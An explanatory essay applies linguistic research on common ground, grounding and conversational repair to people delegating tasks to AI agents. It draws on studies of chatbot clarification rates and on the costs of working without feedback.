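# Common Ground Between People and AI Agents in Task Handoffs

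## How people in conversation reach and repair mutual understanding

Common ground is what two partners know or assume, and take each other to know or assume. Philosophers and psychologists of language use the idea to explain how people understand one another while leaving most things unsaid. It is equally relevant when a person hands a task to an AI agent and turns to something else. An agent here is an AI system built on a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a spreadsheet program. The requester is the person who delegates the task and receives the result.

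Suppose a requester asks an agent for a quarterly sales report and then goes home. The requester means fiscal quarters, and the company's fiscal year starts in February, so its first quarter runs from February to April. The agent assumes calendar quarters, which start in January. Overnight, it pulls the sales records, adds them up correctly and writes a clear report, but every total covers the wrong three months.

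Two colleagues at neighbouring desks would probably have avoided this in a few seconds. One would ask "calendar quarters?", the other would say "no, fiscal", and the work would go ahead. People hardly notice such exchanges, but researchers who record and transcribe conversation have found a good deal of order in them. The classic studies are of conversations between people and predate AI agents by decades.

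### Adding to common ground

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, compare conversation to a piano duet. The players must be playing the same piece, and they must also keep time with each other, which means updating what they share from moment to moment. In talk, Clark and Brennan call this updating grounding: the joint work of establishing that the listener has understood something well enough for the purpose. (AI researchers also use the word for linking words to the world, or answers to sources. Those are separate subjects.)

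A speaker can utter the right sentence at the right time and still fail to add to common ground, though many theories of discourse assumed that this was enough. Clark and Schaefer (1989) challenged that assumption in *Contributing to Discourse* with an example. Ann tells Bob "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may not hear it, or he may think Ann means Diane, or that Connie is leaving her husband. Ann and Bob then have different beliefs about what they share, and whatever they say next builds on the difference.

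Some theorists held the more cautious view that a statement joins the common ground unless somebody signals a problem. Clark and Schaefer thought this was also too weak, because a listener who misunderstands without noticing will not signal one. The agent in the example did not object to "quarterly", but the requester could not tell from that whether it had understood. People therefore look for positive evidence that they have been understood, as well as repairing the problems they notice.

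Clark and Schaefer's contribution model divides a contribution to a conversation into two phases, presentation and acceptance. In the presentation phase, A presents an utterance for B to consider, assuming that if B gives strong enough evidence of understanding, A can believe that B understands. In the acceptance phase, B gives evidence of understanding and expects that A, on registering it, will also believe that B understands. Until both phases are complete, A has spoken but has not yet told or asked B anything.

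One of their cases comes from a collection of recorded everyday English conversations. One man asks another how much time off someone called Norman gets. The listener says "pardon", so the man asks again. The listener answers, "Oh, only Friday and Monday", and the questioner accepts this with a murmured "m". The answer moves the conversation on and also shows how the listener took the question. If he had said "about six hundred pounds a month", the questioner would have known at once that something had gone wrong. By accepting the answer, the questioner confirms that the listener understood the question. The two men can say that the question was complete only after this has happened.

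In Clark and Brennan's account, acceptance can stall because a listener didn't notice that anyone spoke, noticed but didn't catch the words, or caught the words but didn't grasp what the speaker meant. These states, and the fourth state of having understood, are what listeners believe about themselves, so a listener can wrongly believe they have understood. The agent received every word of the evening request intact but misunderstood what the requester meant, and neither side noticed a problem.

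### What counts as evidence, and how much is enough

Evidence of understanding is anything that shows how a listener took an utterance. Clark and Schaefer ranked five kinds. Suppose a colleague, rather than an agent, receives the request for the sales report. The strongest evidence would be a display of the speaker's words, such as repeating "the quarterly sales report". The second strongest would be a demonstration of what the colleague took them to mean, such as saying "so February to April first". The other three, in descending order, are an acknowledgement such as a nod or "okay", a fitting next move such as asking who will read the report, and continued attention alone.

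Traum disputes the order in *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems*. He argues that demonstration usually gives better evidence than display, since a person can repeat words without having understood them. The sales report example supports his view, because a colleague who repeats "quarterly" could still have either kind of quarter in mind, while naming the months shows which one they mean.

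Traum's larger complaint is that when someone simply carries on with a fitting next move, it is hard to tell acceptance from obliviousness. He proposes asking whether the move would have made just as much sense if the earlier utterance had never occurred. A short answer would be incoherent without the question before it, so it is strong evidence that the person heard and understood the question. A remark that would have fitted anyway is weak evidence. The same reasoning also applies to single words. When the agent opens the sales records, that step makes sense only as a response to a request about sales, but it fits calendar quarters as well as fiscal ones. A requester watching this would have good evidence that the agent had understood the general task, but none about how it had interpreted "quarter".

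If every utterance needs acceptance, then an "okay" that accepts one utterance needs accepting too, and the process never ends. Clark and Schaefer answered that each acceptance calls for weaker evidence than the one before. Clark and Brennan added that a fitting next turn, or continued attention, needs no separate acceptance. Traum finds Clark and Schaefer's answer unsatisfactory because the evidence required must eventually fall to zero, and no clear line separates a little evidence from none. In the model he designed for dialogue systems, an acknowledgement needs no acknowledgement in return. Because people do stop in ordinary conversation, the dispute matters more to those who build such systems than to speakers themselves.

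People in conversation seek evidence that they understand each other until they reach the grounding criterion, the level of evidence they need before moving on. Clark and Schaefer define this criterion as a mutual belief that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", so the level rises with the stakes. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) give the example of a man telling a woman where he lives. She will set the criterion high if she wants to be able to get to his house, and low if they are breaking the ice at a party. People raise it further when exact wording matters. In a study that Clark and Brennan describe, callers to British directory enquiries, a telephone service that gives out numbers, repeated the number back to the operator more than 70% of the time.

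Partners can also have different criteria for when something has been understood, without saying so. A five-year-old learning a game may be satisfied that he understands an instruction long before his father is. The pressure to move on falls mostly on the listener. As Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out, a listener who refuses a description implies that the speaker chose it badly, or admits to not knowing something obvious. Listeners therefore put up with gaps and sometimes pretend to understand, trusting that the rest will become clear later or not matter.

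### Sharing the effort

All this checking takes effort, and an older view held that each speaker tries to make as little effort as possible. On that view, a good speaker says the shortest phrase that will let the listener identify the right thing, and then is done. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs call this a literary model because it treats speakers as if they were writing for distant readers, with sole responsibility for the wording.

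In real conversation, speakers say "what's-his-name" and hope for help, break off and start again, or offer a description in a questioning tone because they doubt that it will do. These would be failures if speakers aimed for a short and adequate phrase each time. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain them with the principle of least collaborative effort, which holds that partners try to minimise their combined work from the start of a contribution until they have both accepted it. A speaker who is short of time, or who cannot know what the listener will recognise, may do better to offer a rough phrase and let the listener react than to work out a perfect one. Saving effort on the first attempt means spending more on repair, and people try to keep the total low.

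Their evidence comes from an experiment with tangram figures, which are silhouettes made from the seven simple shapes of a Chinese puzzle. Two students sat at tables with an opaque screen between them, each with the same twelve figures on cards. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange the second set the same way, taking the positions in sequence. They could talk as much as they liked. The experimenters then shuffled both sets and the pair repeated the task, for six trials in total. Eight pairs took part. The six trials took about 25 minutes, with an error rate of 2%.

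Directors used an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 by the sixth, while their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. One director first described a figure as looking "like a person who's ice skating", except for two arms sticking out in front. On the second trial this became "the person ice skating that has two arms?", said with a rising tone, and from the fourth trial on it was "the ice skater". That phrase was enough because of what the two people had already agreed on, and a newcomer would have learned much less from it.

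Within a trial, the task grew easier as the cards ran out, since the last figure needed hardly any description. On the first trial, directors used 4.6 fewer words with each position they moved along. By the sixth, the saving had shrunk to 0.4 words per position, although the number of remaining cards fell at the same rate. By then, the pair were relying on descriptions they had already accepted. Matchers also asked for more detail far less often, in 36% of placements at first and 3% at the end.

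Practice alone does not seem to account for the shortening either. In earlier experiments by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer, which Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite, people who repeatedly described the same figures shortened their phrases less when they spoke into a tape recorder than when a listener could respond. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs acknowledge that their tangram findings do not bear directly on the grounding criterion. All sixteen participants were Stanford undergraduates trying to place every card correctly, so the stakes never varied.

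### Repair

Sometimes a first attempt at mutual understanding fails, and the partners have to repair it. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977) used a large body of taped conversations to work out how people do this in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*. They use "repair" to mean any handling of trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. They prefer it to "correction" because speakers stop to search for a name when they have made no mistake, and let real mistakes pass.

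Their main step was to separate who starts a repair from who completes it. Either person can do either job, and the invented dialogues below show the combinations. In each, Maya is asking Tom for the sales figures.

| Who starts it | Who completes it | When | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Speaker | In the same turn, or just after it | Maya says, "I need sales by month, sorry, by quarter." |
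| Listener | Speaker | Listener asks in the next turn, speaker answers in the one after | Maya says, "I need sales by quarter." Tom asks, "Which quarters?" and she answers, "Fiscal." |
| Speaker | Speaker | In the third turn, once the reply has shown how the listener took the first | Maya asks for the first quarter. Tom says, "January to March, no problem." Maya says, "No, I mean the fiscal quarter." |
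| Speaker | Listener | Speaker gets stuck, listener supplies the missing item | Maya says, "Copy in the new controller, what's her name." Tom says, "Priya." |
| Listener | Listener | In the next turn | Maya says, "The first fiscal quarter ended in March." Tom says, "In April." |

Opportunities for repair come in a fixed order. A speaker can repair an utterance while producing it or just after finishing it. The listener gets a chance in the next turn, and the speaker gets another in the turn after that. Nearly all the repairs that Schegloff and colleagues observed began within these three turns. The review article *Repair* (2018) reports that conversation analysts later found that listeners also start repairs beyond the next turn.

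Conversation favours speakers fixing their own words. Speakers get the first chances to do so, and listeners tend to wait until the speaker has finished, often a little longer, which gives the speaker another chance. Even a listener who knows the right word will often just point out the wrong one. In one recording, a boy says that he likes the waiter over there, his friend asks "Waiter?", and the boy changes it to "waitress". Schegloff and colleagues call this a preference for self-correction, by which they mean a feature of how conversation runs rather than what anyone wants. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* (Goddard and Gillespie, 2025) draws on earlier studies in which speakers completed repairs of their own talk in 16 to 24% of utterances on average, while listeners completed them in 3 to 6%.

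Listeners rarely correct speakers outright, partly because a listener who understands well enough to correct a speaker also understands well enough to carry on, and usually does. A blunt correction can therefore come across as disagreement, so people soften it into a question, as in "You mean narrow?" Schegloff and colleagues noticed one likely exception, based on limited data. Adults correct children more freely, and the same may hold for anyone still learning how to do something.

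The order of these chances for repair shows why the misunderstanding about the sales report went unnoticed. The requester saw nothing to fix while typing, and the agent did not ask because its reading seemed to fit. That left the third turn, when a speaker sees from the reply that the listener has understood the words differently. In conversation the reply arrives within seconds, but here it was the finished report, so the requester could not see the misunderstanding until the work was done.

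In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (2015), Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues counted listeners' requests for repair in informal conversations among families and friends. The conversations were in twelve languages from eight language families, including Argentine Sign Language. They found 2,053 requests in 48.5 hours of video, or about one every 1.4 minutes. Misunderstanding, or the threat of it, is thus routine in conversation, even among people who know each other well.

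The requests took the same three basic forms in every language. A listener can ask an open question such as "Huh?", ask about a particular part, as with "Who?", or offer an interpretation for the speaker to confirm, as with "She had a boy?" Dingemanse and colleagues found that people generally choose the most specific form they can manage. Open questions made up an estimated 39% of requests in untroubled conditions and 78% when noise had covered the speaker's words. "Huh?" would always be the least work for the listener, because it leaves the rest to the speaker, yet people do more when they can. This is good evidence for least collaborative effort, and it comes from everyday talk rather than a laboratory puzzle.

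When two people need to get a task right, most of their requests for repair seem to be proposed interpretations. In *Mm, Wat?*, Ngo, Rollet and colleagues (2025) used recordings of 19 Dutch-speaking pairs who took turns, face to face, identifying unfamiliar geometric objects from each other's descriptions. Of 293 requests for repair, 252 were proposed interpretations, 31 were about a particular part and only 10 were open. In the sales example, a proposed interpretation would be "By quarters, do you mean fiscal quarters?", which the requester could answer with one word.

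Such repairs take little effort in conversation. Across the twelve languages, the request and its answer together were about as long as the utterance they repaired. The effort depends on the medium, however. Clark and Brennan observe that a listener on the telephone can time an "okay" precisely, while in typed exchanges the same word is hard to time and may interrupt the other person. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs suggest that writers whose readers are elsewhere have a weaker duty, which is to try to make sure that the reader should have been able to understand. A requester who sends a message in the evening and goes home is in much the same position.

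## What a person and an AI agent can be said to share

The classic studies of grounding were of people, who can form beliefs about what their partner knows. Researchers disagree about whether an AI agent can form such beliefs, and so about whether a requester and an agent can have common ground.

### The argument against common ground with an agent

The sceptical argument has three premises:

1. Two partners have common ground only if they have mutual beliefs, meaning that each believes something and believes that the other believes it too.
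2. Mutual belief requires each partner to have some model of what the other believes.
3. Language models have no such model of their partner, or have one that is too unreliable to count.

If all three are true, a person and an agent cannot have common ground, however smoothly they work together.

Common ground requires mutual belief because two people can have the same information without it being common ground. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know that she is coming, but neither knows that the other knows. If Betty had written to them jointly, her visit would have been common ground between them.

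*Common Ground* (Stalnaker, 2002) starts from a strict definition on which something is common ground only if everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without limit. People probably don't have infinitely many such beliefs, and some theorists require only three levels. A sceptic can accept this lower standard and still deny that language models meet it.

Connolly, in *Conversations with Chatbots*, sees no good reason in how chatbots are built to think they have intentions, beliefs or knowledge, although theories of conversation rely heavily on such capacities. People and language models can settle on the same words for an object as they talk, much as the tangram pairs settled on "the ice skater". But Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) caution in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* that a model might do this just by repeating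 words already in the conversation, without any shared goal or plan.

The premise about language models is the easiest of the three to challenge, because it depends on the state of the technology. Poelitz and colleagues cite tests from 2024 in which models struggled to infer what users were thinking, but tests that old cannot establish what current models can do. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, urges caution about the word "belief" but thinks less caution is needed as systems gain capabilities. A simple chatbot cannot check whether a pot is full of water, but an agent can at least open the sales records, find that it was wrong about them and change what it does. That is some reason to speak of its beliefs about the records, though not yet of its beliefs about the requester's beliefs.

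### Grounding without mutual belief

People were trying to establish understanding with computers well before language models. *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* (Brennan, 1998) describes a user called Don who wants to copy two documents into a directory named "public". He has forgotten to create the directory, so the computer copies the first document into a new file called "public" and then overwrites it with the second. After each command Don sees only the usual prompt, and he assumes all is well. Both commands are legal, so the computer has no error to report. Only Don could spot the problem, but he has no evidence of how the computer interpreted his commands.

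Brennan recommends that systems give positive evidence of their interpretation, for instance by naming the file they are about to write to, and ask for confirmation before a risky step. Otherwise the user does most of the work of staying coordinated. Yet Brennan reserves the term "common ground" for people, who can be mutually aware that they share knowledge, and uses "shared context" for what a person has with a computer. On this view, grounding is worth supporting even with a machine that cannot take part in mutual belief.

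Stalnaker offers a looser account of common ground itself, based on acceptance. To accept something is to treat it as true for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. Suppose Alice tells Bob at a party that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows that the man's glass contains mineral water, but he knows whom Alice means, so he doesn't correct her. For the purposes of their conversation, it is now common ground that the man is drinking a martini.

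An agent can plausibly accept things in this sense. Once the requester has said that the first fiscal quarter runs from February to April, the agent can use those dates in every later step. Stalnaker still requires each party to believe that the others accept the same things. He points out that even a liar has to believe that the listener has the information needed to interpret the lie. Replacing belief with acceptance therefore removes only part of the sceptic's objection. Keiser (2020) also argues in *The Limits of Acceptance* that Stalnaker's followers have yet to provide a clear and non-circular way of testing their predictions in controversial cases, and agents are a controversial case.

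A fuller reply to the sceptic is that an agent need only keep track of what it and the requester have established, act on it, and treat everything else as open. If it uses fiscal quarters once the requester has specified them, explains terms the requester has not met, and asks about important unsettled points, it does what people need mutual belief to do, whatever is going on inside it.

These views lead to different predictions about an agent's mistakes. If the sceptic is right, an agent may say "understood" and reuse the requester's terms, but it will go wrong when success depends on what the requester believes. It might mention "the adjusted total" to someone who has never heard of an adjustment, and better records would not prevent such mistakes. If tracking is enough, such mistakes should come mainly from gaps in the records, and an agent that can look up who has seen what should make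 few of them.

Poelitz and colleagues treated successful joint action, rather than the right phrases, as evidence of common ground. In their experiment, forty people each worked on four puzzles with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, through text chat. One partner, the helper, could see a target pattern and had to tell the other, the worker, which four of 24 pieces to place and where. People played the helper in half of the sessions and the worker in the rest. In half of the sessions, the helper also received snapshots of the worker's progress.

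Pairs matched the target more often when the helper could see the work. But their accuracy did not reliably improve from one puzzle to the next, with or without the snapshots, even though the relevant pieces recurred. This gives the sceptic some support, since the human pairs in the tangram task became much more efficient by building on what they had already agreed, but it is weak because only ten people took part in each combination of role and view, and all worked with the same model. The benefit of seeing the work fits either position, because a misplaced piece reveals a misunderstanding whether or not the partner has beliefs.

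The tracking view is more useful to a requester, who can check what an agent keeps track of but can hardly check whether it has beliefs. The requester's beliefs matter on either view. Stalnaker calls a context defective when any participant has a false belief about the common ground, and observes that everyone may fail to notice. The context of the quarterly sales report was defective because each side assumed a different kind of quarter.

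### Shared record and private context

Some events become common ground as soon as they happen. In Stalnaker's example, the lights go out on two people in a room, and each knows at once that the other has noticed. A requester and an agent rarely witness an event together. They rely instead on a shared record of messages and files that the requester has supplied or seen and that the agent can access. The agent also has private context that only it has seen, such as the output of its tools, its own notes and its summaries of earlier work. The requester knows things they never wrote down, such as the company's fiscal year.

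The shared record can supply common ground, but not everything in it is common ground. Suppose the agent leaves refunds out of the sales totals and notes this deep in a log. The requester has a link to the log but has not opened it, so the note is still private context. It is not common ground on any account that relies on belief or acceptance, because the requester cannot accept an exclusion they have never heard of.

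The philosopher David Lewis's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, comes closer to counting the unread note as common ground. Lewis built common ground out of reasons to believe, which people can have without actually believing. But the situation must give both parties a reason to believe the particular fact in question. A bare link gives the requester a reason to believe that a log exists, but hardly a reason to believe that refunds are missing from the totals. A plain sentence at the top of the agent's report would give them that reason, even if they skimmed past it. An agent that has only noted the exclusion in the log should therefore treat it as new information for the requester.

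Stored preferences raise a different problem. In March, the requester asks for totals rounded to the nearest thousand, and the agent saves this to a memory file that it consults in later sessions. By September the requester has forgotten the request and is puzzled when the new report arrives with rounded figures. The preference is part of the shared record, since the requester supplied it and the agent still has it, but it is no longer common ground because the requester does not know the agent is relying on it.

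The requester did ask for rounding, and some philosophers define common ground by what people are committed to rather than what they have in mind. By that definition, a forgotten instruction might still be common ground, much as a forgotten promise still binds. This may help decide who is responsible for the rounded figures, but it does not help the requester read them correctly. If the agent added "rounded to the nearest thousand, as you asked in March", it would bring the preference back into common ground and let the requester withdraw it.

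Suppose a new model takes over the same files. It has the whole shared record but took no part in the exchanges that produced it. Suppose also that the requester and the earlier agent had come to call one spreadsheet "the clean version". If no file explains why, the new model has the phrase but no record of what they meant by it. If the files do explain it, the new model can act on the agreement as well as the earlier agent did, and on the tracking view nothing more needs to carry over. The sceptic holds that the requester and the earlier agent never had common ground, and that the files are just useful text.

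The requester may not know that a new model has taken over, and may assume it knows everything they told the old one, including things that were never saved in the files. The new model may also inherit its predecessor's notes, which the requester has never seen, and its reports may use terms from those notes that the requester can't follow. Even without a change of model, an agent can lose details through context compaction, which replaces its long working history with a shorter summary so that it can continue.

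### Evidence that language models presume common ground

Early chat models rarely checked their understanding when a request left room for doubt, which suggests that they did not treat unsettled points as open. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took written conversations between people in which one participant was teaching English, offering emotional support or seeking a charitable donation. For each of that participant's turns, they gave GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, the preceding conversation and had it write the turn instead. Its turns were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement. In the emotional support and donation conversations, it never asked for clarification.

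Shaikh and colleagues partly blame preference training, in which developers train a model towards the answers that people or other models rate more highly. The effect was not uniform. In the emotional support conversations, the open model Mistral asked fewer follow-up questions after such training but produced more acknowledgements. These results are now mainly of historical interest, and they come from substituted turns, so GPT-3.5's replies had no consequences for anyone.

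In a later study, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) sorted the moves in real users' conversations with chatbots into three classes. Advancing acts signal that the conversation is on track, disambiguating acts reduce the risk of misunderstanding, and addressing acts respond to a misunderstanding that has already happened. The examples below are invented.

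| Class | Act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing | Next turn | The user asks for a sales table and the assistant supplies it. |
| Advancing | Acknowledgement | The assistant says, "I see, you need a sales table." |
| Advancing | Follow-up | The user asks, "Can you add last year's figures?" |
| Disambiguating | Clarification | The assistant asks, "Do you mean fiscal quarters?" |
| Disambiguating | Overresponse | The user asks for one total and the assistant adds a long analysis. |
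| Addressing | Repair | The user says, "I meant fiscal quarters, not calendar ones." |
| Addressing | Reformulation | The user gets a poor answer and puts the same request in other words. |
| Addressing | Restart | The user gives up and begins a new session with the same request. |

"Repair" is narrower here than in the work of Schegloff and colleagues: it means directly correcting a partner's misunderstanding.

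Shaikh and colleagues applied the scheme to two logs of people using chatbots, WildChat and Bing Chat. WildChat's users had free access to several OpenAI models in return for sharing their conversations, while Bing Chat was a large commercial service. For comparison, they used MultiWOZ, a collection of task-based conversations in which a person played the assistant. The language model GPT-4o-mini labelled the turns, and it agreed reasonably well with three of the researchers on 108 messages they had labelled by hand.

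Users had to do far more correcting with chatbots than with human assistants. In the human conversations, repairs made up 3% of users' turns and reformulations 4%. For the chatbot logs, the paper reports averages of 18% for repairs and 5% for reformulations. The last two figures may be switched, because the paper also says that restarts, at 10.7% of WildChat sessions, were more common than repairs. Either way, repairs and reformulations together made up about 23% of users' turns with chatbots and 7% with human assistants.

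The paper's headline finding, that language models are three times less likely than people to start a clarification, rests on chatbots asking for clarification in 2% of their turns and their users in 6%. However, the people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ also asked in 2% of their turns. A low rate is not a failing in itself, since the right rate depends on how much the request leaves open. The amount of correcting users had to do afterwards suggests that the chatbots asked too little.

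Other differences support the same conclusion. The chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the chatbots did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. The chatbots also produced many acknowledgements, which the researchers thought could give users a false sense of being understood. The researchers warn that the tasks differed between the collections, so some of these gaps may reflect what people were asking for.

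Trouble early in a conversation tended to continue. In WildChat, the chance of an addressing act was 12% at the first turn, and 30% at the next turn if the first had contained one. In Bing Chat the figures were 8% and 32%. Good starts also tended to continue. In WildChat, the chance of an advancing act rose from 32% to 47% when the previous turn had been one. An early correction is therefore a useful warning that more may follow, though these figures do not prove that one misunderstanding causes the next. A difficult or vague request could cause several in a row.

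To compare models, the researchers built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. They trained a small model to predict, from the request alone, what kind of turn the user would take next, and selected requests for which its predictions were confident and correct. A model passed if it asked a clarifying question where the user would probably have had to clarify or correct something, asked a follow-up question where the user would probably have followed up, and did neither where neither was needed.

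The models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were right about 96% of the time when no question was needed and about 2% of the time when one was. The scoring is strict. For example, a direct answer to a request about what causes tailbone pain counts as a failure, though many users would be content with one. When the researchers used their predictor to tell a small Llama model when to ask, it scored 54% overall, while the other models averaged 23%. Part of that gain came from the test's design, because the same kind of predictor had selected the test requests.

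These models are all old, and the logs record ordinary chat rather than delegated work, so the rates may not hold for current agents. A requester who has left after handing off a task also cannot object in the next message, as chat users could.

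## How working apart changes the costs of reaching understanding

Clark and Brennan argue that the medium explains why a mix-up that a quick check would settle at neighbouring desks can last until morning when people work apart. Partners try to keep their combined effort low in any medium, but the effort each method of reaching understanding takes depends on the medium. A nod takes almost no effort across a table but is impossible in a letter, so letter writers rely on other methods, which require different kinds of effort.

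### What each medium allows

Clark and Brennan list eight properties of a medium that affect how partners can check their understanding. They call these constraints because people must find another way to check when a medium lacks one. The entries below for face-to-face talk and email come from Clark and Brennan. The other two columns apply their definitions to an agent that the requester watches on a screen and to one that works in the background, assuming both sides type.

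| Property | Face to face | Email | Agent the requester watches | Agent in the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence: partners share the same physical surroundings | Yes | No | No, though they may share a screen or files | No |
| Visibility: partners can see each other | Yes | No | One way: the requester sees the agent's steps | No |
| Audibility: partners communicate by speaking | Yes | No | No | No |
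| Cotemporality: a message arrives roughly as the sender produces it | Yes | No | Roughly | No |
| Simultaneity: both can send and receive at once | Yes | No | Only if the agent accepts messages while it works | No |
| Sequentiality: turns cannot get out of order | Yes | No | Mostly | No |
| Reviewability: the receiver can go back over a message | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Revisability: the sender can revise a message before the partner gets it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

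By these measures, messaging a background agent is just like emailing a colleague. The important difference is that an agent may start work on an unclear request at once, whereas a colleague can leave an unclear email until the sender replies. The agent's calculations, files and later decisions then all depend on how it interpreted the request.

Watching an agent work seems closer to conversation, but its steps may go by too fast to serve as feedback. In *From Tokens to Structure* (2026), a study of how people read code while a model is producing it, one participant complained that ChatGPT would "spit out 50 lines of code in less than a second" and preferred to read it afterwards. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), Pu, Cai and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of agents at a large technology company. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions,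 and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But they mostly found the record of its steps illegible, and watching often felt like wasted time. A requester who watched the sales agent could have seen it select records from 1 January, but that might have been one line among hundreds.

### Instructions without feedback

Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, measured what people lose when they cannot see each other's work, and when they cannot interact at all. In each pair of students, the director had a finished model of six to eight Lego blocks. The builder could not see it and had to copy it from the director's instructions. Each pair did this for ten models.

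In twenty-eight pairs, the partners sat at opposite ends of a table and talked as much as they liked. For half of them, a low barrier kept the director from seeing the builder's blocks and hands. In ten more pairs, the director recorded the instructions alone. The builder worked from the recording in a later session and could pause and rewind it.

| | Talking, blocks visible | Talking, blocks hidden | Recorded instructions |
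|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per model | 90 seconds | 194 seconds | 274 seconds to record, then 245 to build |
| Models with an error | 4% | 5% | 39% |
| Blocks wrong | 0.6% | 0.8% | 12.5% |

When directors could see the blocks, pairs worked more than twice as fast, largely because they could check things without describing them. A builder would hold a block over a spot and wait for a "yes". In 16 video clips that Clark and Krych analysed, directors broke off their own sentences at least 44 times to respond to what the builder was doing. One pair tried a block in four positions in four seconds, and the director rejected three and accepted the last. On one block model that Clark and Krych timed, checking took 5% of the time when the blocks were visible and 21% when they were hidden. A second barrier, which hid the partners' faces on half the trials, made no measurable difference.

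Pairs who could talk but not see the blocks were slower but almost as accurate. Recording the instructions made both speed and accuracy worse. Clark and Krych give 183 seconds rather than 194 for the hidden-blocks pairs in this comparison. Either figure is well below the time directors spent recording or builders spent building from the recordings. Each block model took about 366 seconds of the two people's combined time with conversation and 519 without it.

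The errors seem to have come mainly from the instructions. The least successful builder got all ten models wrong, with 53% of the blocks out of place. Clark and Krych gave the same recording to a second builder, who got nine models and 47% of the blocks wrong. Builders paused or rewound an average of 7.7 times, but they could not recover what the director had left out by replaying the recording. Even the most accurate of these pairs did only as well as the least accurate pair who could talk.

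This is the closest human parallel to a request that someone sends to an agent before going home. The director had to guess what the builder would find unclear, and the builder could study the instructions but not ask about them. The error rates may not apply to agents. An agent can look for the fiscal year in the company's files, whereas the builder had only the recording. A requester can also redraft a written message, and Clark and Krych note that professional writers learn to manage without immediate feedback. But the directors had the finished model in front of them, and a requester may have only a rough idea of the result they want.

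### Who pays for what

Clark and Brennan break the work of grounding into eleven costs. The speaker does the work of formulation and production, the addressee does the work of reception and understanding, and both share the rest. With a background agent, much of this work moves to the requester. In the table, "measured" means researchers have measured the effect with AI systems or their users, "reported" means users have described it in interviews or surveys, and "inferred" means it follows from the theory or from experiments involving only people.

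| Cost | What it covers | With a background agent | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Planning and rewording a message | Low for the agent, higher for a requester who must foresee problems | Inferred |
| Production | Speaking, typing or writing it | Very low for the agent | Measured |
| Reception | Listening or reading, and waiting while the partner produces a turn | Falls on the requester, who has to read the results | Measured in live sessions |
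| Understanding | Working out what the message means | Falls on the requester, who did not see the work | Measured for code |
| Start-up | Getting a partner's attention and opening an exchange | Falls on the requester, who has to find the work and recall it | Reported |
| Delay | Holding back a message to prepare it, which keeps the partner waiting | Falls on the requester if they need the result soon | Reported |
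| Asynchrony | Losing the precise timing of reactions | The requester cannot stop a mistake as it happens | Inferred |
| Speaker change | Passing the turn to the other partner | A question interrupts the requester or leaves the agent idle | Reported |
| Display | Pointing at things or showing them | Low for an agent that can attach files, but the requester cannot point as the work goes on | Inferred |
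| Fault | The consequences of a mistake in a message | Grows as the agent builds on its misreading | Inferred |
| Repair | Putting the mistake right | The requester has to find and explain it, and the agent redoes the work | Inferred |

Production costs fall sharply when an agent does the writing. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Adults read about five tokens a second. An agent therefore writes six to nine times as fast as its requester can read, and it can redraft a report several times before anyone sees it.

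Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, tried to measure how much effort this writing and reading takes from the user. They counted each token the user wrote as one unit and each token the agent wrote as half a unit, since reading is usually faster than writing. In one set of sessions, people planned trips with an agent built on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old. Among the sessions with the best results, the user's effort ranged from 854 to 60,324 units, about a 70-fold difference. A language model graded the results, and two of the researchers agreed with it fairly well on a sample.

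These were live sessions, so they show how much the burden can vary rather than how much it rises when the user leaves. Token counts also don't measure attention. Someone who skims a long report spends less effort than the formula assumes, and may understand less. When people worked with an agent on a summary of earlier research, sessions that took more effort tended to produce better work, but in a data visualisation task the better sessions tended to be shorter. In the most productive sessions, agents asked questions earlier and users did less to repair misunderstandings.

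Reading all of an agent's work doesn't guarantee understanding it. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who used coding agents understood their code less well than people who used a chatbot. Agent users who reviewed each changed file did better than those who accepted changes automatically, but still fell short of the chatbot users' average. People whose code was shorter and had fewer comments understood it better, but this is a correlation, and simpler programs may just be easier to follow.

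Agents often give people more to understand than the task requires. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that coding agents' fixes for a standard set of software problems were consistently longer than the reference solutions. An agent can also write tests, but the requester then has to check whether the tests reflect what they wanted. Some developers put off understanding the code. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software engineering agents, uses the term "comprehension debt" for code that teams knowingly accept before they can explain or safely maintain it. One participant described giving bugs back to the AI to analyse and fix because people could not understand the code.

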